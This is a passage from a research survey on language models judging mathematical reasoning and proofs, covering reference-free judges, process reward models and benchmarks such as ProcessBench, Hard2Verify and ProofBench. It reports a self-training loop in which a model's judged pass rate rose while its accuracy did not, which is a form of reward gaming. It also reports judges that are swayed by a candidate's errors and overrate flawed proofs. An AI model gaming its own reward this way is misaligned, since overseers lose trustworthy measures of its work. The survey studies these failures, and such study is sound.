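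| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Plain + definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Plain + analysis | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Plain + own answer | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All but definition | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
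| All but analysis | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All but own answer | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The effect of each addition varies by dataset, which the averages don't show. On the maths problems, nearly all the improvement comes from the judge's own answer. Removing it from the full prompt lowers the result from 0.82 to 0.62, while removing the analysis lowers it by only 0.01. On e-SNLI, the analysis matters most. On Cosmos QA, nothing helps much, and the best result comes from leaving out the judge's own answer. A likely reason for these differences is that the prompts for the last three datasets all have the judge decide whether a situation supports a claim. Its own answer is then mostly a yes or a no, which gives it little to compare the reasoning with.

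The best reference-free ROSCOE metric averaged 0.26, and ReCEval scored 0.36 on GSM8K. With human-written references, ROSCOE reached 0.81 on GSM8K, almost the same as SocREval without references. These comparisons favour the older metrics, since He and colleagues chose the best metric in each suite for each dataset.

The full prompt cost less than 2.1 times as much as the plain one. Its results were stable across six wordings, averaging 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01. It helped mainly by making GPT-4 less likely to overrate chains that ended in a wrong answer. Agreement with the experts on whether a chain deserved a 5 rose from 69% to 80%, but agreement on the exact mark rose only from 48% to 52%.

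Analysing first may not help on other tasks. *SOCREVAL* tests one judge, GPT-4, on four datasets. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of 20 datasets, found that having models reason before judging did not consistently improve agreement with people. GPT-4 was also much stronger than the models whose work it marked in *SOCREVAL*, so it could probably solve most of the problems itself.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

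One GSM8K problem shows what can go wrong. Blake runs back and forth on a 100-yard field 15 times. Kelly runs back and forth once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. The task is to find how much farther the winner runs. Blake covers 15 × 200 = 3,000 yards and Kelly covers 200 + 34 × 80 = 2,920, so the answer is 80 yards. The candidate solution left out the return trips and Kelly's first run, and answered 1,500 − 1,360 = 140. Human raters gave this solution a 2.

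With the plain prompt plus its own answer, GPT-4 also got 140 and gave the solution a 4, a false acceptance caused by a shared error. In its working for Kelly, it wrote 2 × 40 × 34 = 1,360, but the product is 2,720. It had set up the calculation correctly and then apparently copied the candidate's number, which was in the prompt.

With the full prompt, GPT-4 answered 280 and gave the solution a 2, matching the human raters. He et al. present this as a success, but 280 is also wrong because it leaves out Kelly's first run. The judge reached the right verdict because its wrong answer differed from the candidate's. If the candidate had reached the correct answer, 80, with every step correct, a judge comparing it with 280 could have failed it, which would be a false rejection.

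Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly and accepts a solution only if the final answer matches its own. This judge is more likely to reject a correct solution than to accept a wrong one. When the candidate is right, every mistake by the judge causes a false rejection, so the false rejection rate is 10%. When the candidate is wrong, the judge accepts only if it makes the same mistake. If a fifth of the judge's mistakes match the candidate's, the false acceptance rate is 2%. A judge that tends to repeat the candidate's mistakes, perhaps because the same model wrote both, would have a higher false acceptance rate, but it could not exceed 10%.

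A judge can also solve a problem correctly and still give the wrong score. In another problem, a player scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. The candidate solution correctly gave the total as 4 + 5 = 9. GPT-4 also got 9, but it gave the solution a 1, where people had given it a 5. GPT-4 was prompted to take its own response into account, but nothing ensures that the score matches the comparison.

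### Committing to an answer first

A prompt can make a judge compare its own final answer with the candidate's by requiring it to state its own first. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using small Qwen3 models on GSM8K. The wrong answers came from a model that had to reply in a fixed format with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. When told to solve the problem again and compare, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate's still visible, it accepted 1.2%.

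The judge could solve about 93% of these problems. By the reasoning above, a judge that works independently can't falsely accept more often than it errs, so its false acceptance rate here should have been at most about 7%. The actual rate of 71.9% shows that the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's "own" solution, as also happened to GPT-4 with the bookstore problem. An evaluator can test for this influence by measuring how often the judge solves the questions alone. If its false acceptance rate is higher than its error rate, the candidate's answers are influencing it.

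This matters most when the judge's verdicts become a training reward. Zhou had a model write answers, judge them itself and then train on its own preferences. On the full GSM8K test set, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. If a is the model's accuracy, f the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

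pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − ar.

Before training, with a = 0.209, f = 0.651 and r = 0.036, the gap was 0.51. It rose to about 0.74 after training. The formula shows that the gap can never exceed 1 − a, because the judge can be too generous only about wrong answers. When the model could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 0.09. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so a small gap can mean that there were few wrong answers to accept.

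Adding more judges had limited benefit. After training, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only when all three agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Zhou argues that a judge without a reference scores how plausible an answer looks, and that different judges find the same answers plausible. When the reward came from a judge that committed to an answer first, false acceptances stayed at zero throughout training.

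These are small models on easy problems, and the method compares only final answers, so it misses invalid working, just as answer matching does. It also can't help with a proof, because the question already states the conclusion and two sound arguments may share nothing else.

### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

Zhou's judge could solve nearly all the problems it graded, whereas Krumdick and colleagues studied what happens when a judge can't solve a problem. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to their finance questions and to the MT-Bench maths and reasoning questions, whose references they had corrected by hand. Human annotators marked each response three times against a reference and were told to fail any response with an error in any part. For the finance questions, the annotators were the financial professionals themselves. The researchers left out the 14%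 of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, one response was correct and the other incorrect, and each judge saw the pair in both orders. Since the annotators had also marked the judges' own responses, the researchers could separate the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas with the human verdicts for four of the judges:

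| Judge | Its own response | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
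| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, the judges were fairly reliable on questions they had answered correctly and poor on the rest. Writing an answer first helped on the questions they got right, but on the others it made no difference or made the judges less reliable. On those other questions, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, which is more than the margin of error, while the drops for Llama and Qwen were within the margin of error.

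The last column is good evidence that models judge poorly on questions they get wrong mainly because they lack the correct answer, not simply because those questions are harder to mark. With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so it could follow the responses well enough. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.63 with a reference on the questions it had got wrong, about twice GPT-4o's kappa without one.

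The pattern also held when the judges marked one response at a time. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human one. On questions it had answered correctly, its kappa with the human reference was unexpectedly lower, at 0.59, possibly just because kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. The pairwise figures are easier to compare because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

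A reference can come from a model instead of a person, as long as it is correct. On questions where annotators had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to make them wrong. A judge that faithfully followed a wrong reference would also score low, so the 0.21 doesn't show that the judges were confused. They sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. Someone building a test can therefore have experts check a model's solutions instead of writing their own.

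These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. But people most want help grading at the edge of what models can do, where the same difficulty returns. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges working in three languages still tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes were generally improvements on a sample with human marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar generosity in 12 judges rating general chatbot responses. The judges' scores bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run.

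Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample of answers against references before relying on a judge without them. This takes less work than writing a reference for every question, and it shows how lenient the judge's scores are on that material.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking a solution is easier than finding one for some problems but not for others, depending on what the judge has to know. A familiar argument for model judges is that checking is easier, so a judge should be able to mark work it couldn't have produced. Krumdick and colleagues' results seem to clash with this argument.

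In another problem from the SocREval data, a football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and the task is to find how many it won. The candidate answered 7. The judge can see without any algebra that this is wrong, because 7 wins would leave 15 losses. The correct answer, 15, passes the same test because it leaves 7 losses. Checking is easier here because the judge can put the answer back into the question. The same is true of a proposed root of an equation or factor of a large number.

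In one of the finance questions, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The question is how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The reference spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the nine months in 2023 cost 21,000/2 × 9/12 = $7,875. A response that records only the $3,000 paid by December would contain no arithmetic error. To reject it, the judge has to know the accounting rule, which it would also need to answer the question. Similarly, each sum in the 280 solution is correct, but the solution leaves out Kelly's first run because it misreads the question.

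Written arguments fall somewhere between these cases. A reader may notice a division by zero in a proof they could never have written, and that one step is enough to reject it. Accepting the proof takes much more work because every step has to hold, including those the writer left out. So a judge that can't solve a problem may still be useful for detecting faulty arguments, but its approval means much less. GPT-4o and Llama had kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 on questions they had got wrong, which fits this view. These values are well above zero, so the judges could detect something, but far too low to rely on.

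### Testing whether the steps support the answer

A different approach is to test the reasoning itself, without asking whether the answer matches the judge's. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, designed a score for maths that combines four signals:

- how likely each step is to follow from the problem and the earlier steps;
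- whether the steps support the final answer;
- how often the model reaches the same answer when it solves the problem again;
- how similar the reasoning is across the solutions that reach the most common answer.

The second signal includes an experiment that changes a step in the written solution and checks whether the answer changes. In a GSM8K problem about ducks, there are 16 eggs, the owner uses 7, and she sells the other 9 at $2 each for $18. If an editor changes "9 eggs" to "8 eggs", leaves the rest of the working alone and hides the answer, a model that continues from the edited solution should answer $16. If it still answers $18, the written step probably didn't lead to the answer. This experiment should help expose the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues described, where a correct result appears without support.

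The final score is a weighted geometric mean, so that strong signals can't make up for a very weak one. With equal weights, three signals at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 0.52. If the weak signal falls to zero, the geometric mean does too, while the ordinary average is still 0.675. The system gives no score if it can't make at least two valid edits, and its judges must come from a different model family than the model that wrote the solution.

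Shukla and colleagues present a design and a preregistered plan to test it on two sets of maths problems, so its accuracy is still unknown. The method takes much more work than a single verdict because it needs repeated solutions, edits and checks on the edits. They acknowledge that the third and fourth signals can both be high when a model repeats a misconception every time.

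## Finding the step where the reasoning goes wrong

A pass or fail for a whole solution doesn't show where the reasoning goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a problem that asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. In its third step, it turns cos 208° into cos(−28°) by using cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The fourth step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the error in the third step leads to an answer of 28 instead of 152.

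A judge could label every step of this solution, name the first wrong step, or pass or fail the whole solution. Pass-or-fail grading is the easiest to get right by luck, because a judge that rejects the solution over a valid step still reaches the correct verdict. Naming the first wrong step is much harder to get right that way. Labelling every step gives the most information, but the judge needs a rule for the fourth step, which is valid in itself even though it depends on an earlier mistake.

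### Steps built on an earlier error

Examiners often give credit for later work that follows correctly from a wrong result, which is called "error carried forward". ProcessBench avoids the issue by asking only for the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires a label on every step and does not allow error carried forward. Under its instructions to annotators, a solution that writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8 has two wrong steps.

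A judge's score can change a lot depending on whether steps that rely on an earlier mistake also count as flawed. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step and every later step depends on that mistake. Under the strict rule, seven steps are flawed, and under the lenient rule, only the fourth is. A judge that flags only the fourth step has found the actual mistake, but under the strict rule it has missed six of the seven. The prompt therefore has to state the rule, as the Hard2Verify prompts do. The strict rule suits proofs, because a step that rests on a false claim proves nothing. A teacher who wants to know what a student can do may prefer the lenient rule.

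The first step that looks wrong may also come after the one that caused the error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step twice, once against what comes before it and once for whether it can support the next step. When a step passes the first check but fails the second, their method splits that stretch of reasoning into smaller steps, checks again, and then compares the possible origins of the error. If the checks were perfect, adding the second could only flag an error earlier, but with a real judge it also adds chances for a false alarm.

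### Balanced F1

Studies of step-checking usually report a score that Pandit and colleagues call balanced F1. If a is the judge's accuracy on sound steps and b its accuracy on flawed ones, then

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on sound steps and its accuracy on flawed ones, whereas balanced accuracy is their ordinary mean. On Hard2Verify, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 98.4% of sound steps but only 10.1% of flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy of 54.3% hides how badly it does at finding flawed steps, which is the main thing people want from a judge. Its balanced F1 was much lower, at 18.4%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two rates.

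A judge that passes every step scores zero. But a judge that tosses a coin for each step scores 50%, far more than Llama, even though Llama's verdicts contain slightly more information than a coin's. So a low balanced F1 can mean that a judge is lopsided and not that it knows nothing. (ProcessBench calls the same measure simply "F1". The usual F1 score is different, because it combines recall with precision, the share of flagged steps that really are flawed.)

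### Critics and process reward models

A prompted critic is a general language model that is told to check a solution and writes out its analysis before giving a verdict. A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution. Its developers typically take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number, and train it on steps labelled right or wrong. Most process reward models output only scores, with no written analysis.

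Having people label each step is expensive. PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, has 800,000 step labels for 12,000 problems. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight completions per step and labelled a step correct if any of them reached that answer.

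These labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. If a step contains a sign error but one of the eight completions corrects it and reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct. A sound step counts as wrong if the problem is too hard for the model to finish, because all eight completions fail.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench. Training on completion labels gave a balanced F1 of 40.1%, and training on a model judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions gave 46.5%. Human labels gave 56.5% with less than a third as much data. The order reversed when the reward models picked the best of eight answers to each problem, with completion labels doing best (65.9%) and human labels worst (64.9%). This second test scores only final answers, so it favours a model that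 predicts success over one that checks steps. None of these reward models beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

Some reward models seem to have shifted from grading the steps to grading the answer. Four of the open models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Most also missed more than half of the errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues improved their own models by keeping only the solutions on which the completions and a model judge agreed about where the error was. Their larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3% on ProcessBench. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result in its comparison and attributed this to large-scale step labels.

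The two kinds of judge have since become harder to tell apart. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that write their verdicts as text, using labels made without reference answers. A model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote on each step set its label. The best of these reward models scored 67.5% on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4% reached when the labelling model could see the correct answer. The explanation is that, with the answer in view, the labelling model tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to fail sound steps in those that didn't. So although a reference answer helps a judge decide whether an answer is right, as Krumdick and colleagues found, it can make the judge less accurate on the steps.

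### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to school and competition maths problems. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Although they didn't have to solve the problems, they hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the model judges did not get.

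The researchers dropped a solution if no three of five annotators agreed on the same step, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The test is therefore probably easier than the material it came from, because it leaves out the solutions that experts disagreed about.

The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, 3.5% of the solutions to school problems contained a flawed step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. This study is much larger than Mang and colleagues' and adds to the evidence that a right answer is a weaker sign of sound reasoning when problems are harder.

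Critics beat reward models in the first results. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9%, and GPT-4o 61.9%. The existing reward models scored between 26.6% and 42.1%, and one the researchers trained on PRM800K reached 56.5%. Since o1-mini was a small model from 2024, its high score left little room to measure how much better stronger judges were.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify, a harder test, in October 2025. They took 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After removing badly formatted ones, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. More than three-quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so a judge can't grade those simply by comparing the final answer with a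 memorized one.

The annotation took over 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They worked from official solutions, and three rounds of review followed the first labelling. A step passed only if it was correct and properly supported, so when a step used a theorem, the annotators checked that its conditions held. They marked 1,080 steps as sound and 780 as flawed. Omitted cases are hard to label in any scheme that judges individual steps, because no step contains the omission.

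These are the results, in percent, for some of the 29 judges the researchers tested. The last three columns give balanced F1 for labelling steps, passing or failing whole solutions, and naming the first error.

| Judge | Right on sound steps | Right on flawed steps | Steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
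| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The judges differ almost entirely in the second column of figures. The weak ones mark nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim at a single point and then used it as if it held in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, marked both faulty steps correct.

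GPT-5 correctly rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 62.7% of them, which also shows how different the tasks are. The figures for whole solutions and first errors are less precise than those for steps. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were sound throughout, so each one changes a judge's accuracy on sound solutions by 2.4 points.

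Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3% on ProcessBench to 37.3% on the same task in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. They describe this as well below random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline applies to yes-or-no labels, but this task requires naming a step. A judge that tossed a coin to decide whether there was an error, and then picked one of nine steps at random, would be right on 50% of sound solutions and less than 6% of flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of about 10%. So the reward model has some ability to locate errors, but much less than one would expect from its ProcessBench score.

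Several things could explain the drop. The problems are harder, the solutions come from stronger models, and many of the solutions are proofs. The proofs probably matter a good deal for this model, because its training labels relied partly on whether completions reached a known final answer, and a proof has no final answer.

### How to ask, and how long to let the judge think

A judge can name the first wrong step directly, or it can label every step and a program can then pick the first one labelled wrong. Pandit and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that 12 did better when they labelled every step and 11 did worse. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's balanced F1 for first errors from 69.7% to 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 62.8%. It lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6% and GPT-4.1's from 21.3% to 11.9%.

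The researchers suggest that labelling each step forces a model to examine it more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the step. The results for the strongest models fit this explanation, but the split is so even that it is worth trying both. The best wording may also depend on the benchmark, since *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that prompts tuned for ProcessBench or Hard2Verify did not transfer well to others.

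More thinking helped every model that Pandit and colleagues tried it on. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high took gpt-oss-120B from 61.5% to 74.6% on step labels and the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7% to 70.9%. GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its low setting. Running gpt-oss-20B up to 16 times on the low setting and taking a majority vote on each step made almost no difference. They concluded that checking steps is a sequential task, so several checks with little reasoning can't replace one with more.

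Later results suggest that the voting was at least part of the problem. Suppose each of three checks has a 40% chance of catching a given flaw, independently of the others. A majority vote catches the flaw only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single check. Accepting a flag from any of the three catches it 78% of the time, but also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, accepting every flag raises that to 14%.

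*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined five small and medium open models on Hard2Verify, the best of which scored 65.4% alone. A majority vote scored only 54.9%, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Counting a step as flawed if any model flagged it scored 79.4%. Having the models argue over their findings raised the score only slightly, to 80.8%. Pooling can hurt when one judge is much better than the rest. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% alone, but 81.5% when its flags were pooled with those of four weaker models.

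### Checking one's own work

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify, so Pandit and colleagues could see how each model judged its own work. Gemini correctly passed 92.9% of the sound steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the others'. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to spot in general. All three judges caught Claude's mistakes most easily, and Claude wrote the weakest solutions.

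The researchers also asked whether checking is easier than solving. On nearly every problem, a model accurately judged a larger share of its own steps than it had written correctly. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

However, the comparison favours checking. A model that marks all its own steps correct agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps it got right, so the share of steps it judges correctly equals the share it got right, without any checking. To judge more steps correctly than it got right, it needs to catch only slightly more real errors than it raises false alarms. The ranking of the judges is a better sign of what checking requires. It roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems, which agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges did poorly on questions they had answered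 incorrectly.

### Scores in 2026

The top score on step labels had barely changed by August 2026. Using the original prompt, Wang, Singh and colleagues measured 85.3% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. GPT-5 had scored 85.8% the year before. Progress may have stalled, or the labels may limit how high a model can score, since careful mathematicians can disagree about whether a step needs more support. Stronger models have come out since then, so the top score may now be higher.

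With a new, longer prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5% and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4%. Because the prompt changed, comparing these scores with those from 2025 doesn't show that Gemini has got worse. The new prompt limits judges to reporting problems they can describe very specifically, and most judges missed many flawed steps when using it. The same gpt-oss-120B model scored 74.6% with the original prompt and between 65% and 69% with the new one.

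Three copies of gpt-oss-120B that discussed their findings reached 82.3%, close to GPT-5.4. Running them on all 200 solutions cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6. Scores were much lower on DeltaBench, which has long reasoning chains on science, code and general questions as well as maths. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8% there, the three copies 61.5% and Opus 4.6 58.4%.

Another approach changes the text that the judge reads. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The judge checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block relies on are true. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used it as if it showed that all the nonzero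 elements of S had the same sign. The judge caught the error when the two statements were side by side in one block.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the flawed steps over eight pooled runs, with or without the rewriting, but the rewriting reduced false alarms by 28%. Errors in research mathematics were harder to find. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight runs missed roughly 40% of the errors.

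### Right step, wrong reason

Most of these tests check where a judge places the error but not how it explains the error. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's verdicts can be accurate even when its explanations are of little help. Training a model on example critiques raised its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones on a 2025 competition from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the model that had written the solutions used these critiques to revise them, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague. Rewarding it for critiques that led to correct revisions raised accuracy after revision to 21.2%.

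A model seems to correct more solutions when it gets a good explanation of the errors as well as their location. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition solutions that their jury had flagged. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were at fault, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them and how serious each fault was.

Barkallah and colleagues built a small test in which a judge gets credit only if its objection to a proof matches one made by an expert referee. The test uses 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which the referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it checked them block by block, a difference of only about three errors. In both cases, roughly a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had reported.

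## Grading whole proofs, with and without a marking scheme

A judge that has found an error in a proof still has to decide how much the error matters. Examiners at mathematical olympiads usually give each proof a whole-number grade from 0 to 7, where 7 means complete and correct and a low grade means the writer made some useful progress. To keep their grades consistent, they use a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on a particular problem.

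One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't real. A marking scheme for it gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials both lack the same power of x, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof with a flawed last step gets at most 5, and one that only tries examples gets nothing. A reference solution gives one complete proof, but it doesn't specify how many points a partial proof should get.

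### What to give the judge

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench to find out what a judge needs to grade like an expert. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Experts with olympiad or similar experience graded all the proofs, and graded 41% twice. The two grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

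Six models then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives each model's mean error, the average distance in points between its grades and the experts'.

| Judge | Both | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
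| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference, o3 overrated proofs by 0.92 points on average. With both, the overrating disappeared. The scheme alone cut o3's error by 0.61 points, compared with 0.35 for the reference alone. For DeepSeek-R1, the scheme alone cut the error by more than half, while the reference alone made hardly any difference.

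Five of the six models did better with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference, though the difference is tiny for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because adding the reference made every model more generous, by 0.31 to 0.82 points. Four of the models were already too generous with the scheme alone, so the reference moved them further from the experts. But o3 had been 0.38 points too strict, so the reference brought it almost exactly into line with them.

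Without the reference or the marking scheme, o3 overrated weak proofs most, giving those that experts had graded 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. In one proof for a problem from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, o3 had used an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. When o3 graded this proof without the two documents, it described the proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With them, it found the flaw and gave 1. The overrating was also large on problems that o3 couldn't solve itself, which agrees with what Krumdick and colleagues found for finance questions.

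### How much comes from sharing a scheme

The experts and the judges used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the reference solutions. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, and graders could depart from a scheme when a proof took a different valid route. Even so, judges and experts will agree partly because they follow the same scheme.

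Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 new schemes along with the reference. With the reference alone, o3's mean error was 1.33. Adding the schemes that the experts had used reduced it by 0.37 points, to 0.96. Adding new schemes from the same model and prompt reduced it by only 0.17, to 1.16, and adding schemes that o3 had written reduced it by 0.13, to 1.20. More than half of the benefit of adding schemes therefore seems to come from o3 using the same ones as the experts. This estimate is rough, because each mean error is uncertain by more than 0.1 points.

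The experts could also look at an AI-written judgment before grading, which may have pulled their grades towards the models'.

Sharing a marking scheme is still reasonable. Competition examiners do it because the value of an incomplete proof is partly a convention, which a judge has to be given. But the error of 0.96 is for a judge that was given the convention. If a model writes the scheme for a new problem, the judge's error against independent examiners' grades is likely to be nearer 1.2.

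A scheme may also matter less when the judge only has to pass or fail a proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-30B, a small open model, with and without a scheme on 204 competition proofs, most of them flawed. The scheme raised precision, the share of accepted proofs that were correct, only from 22.9% to 24.5%. The model accepted nearly every sound proof either way. After the model was trained on about 3,000 graded proofs, a scheme raised its precision from 54.0% to 59.7%. A scheme mostly sets the points for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail judge doesn't need to know. The untrained model may also have been too weak to use the scheme.

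### The errors that remain

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median as the final grade. Its mean error was 0.93, only slightly lower than the 0.98 of an average single run.

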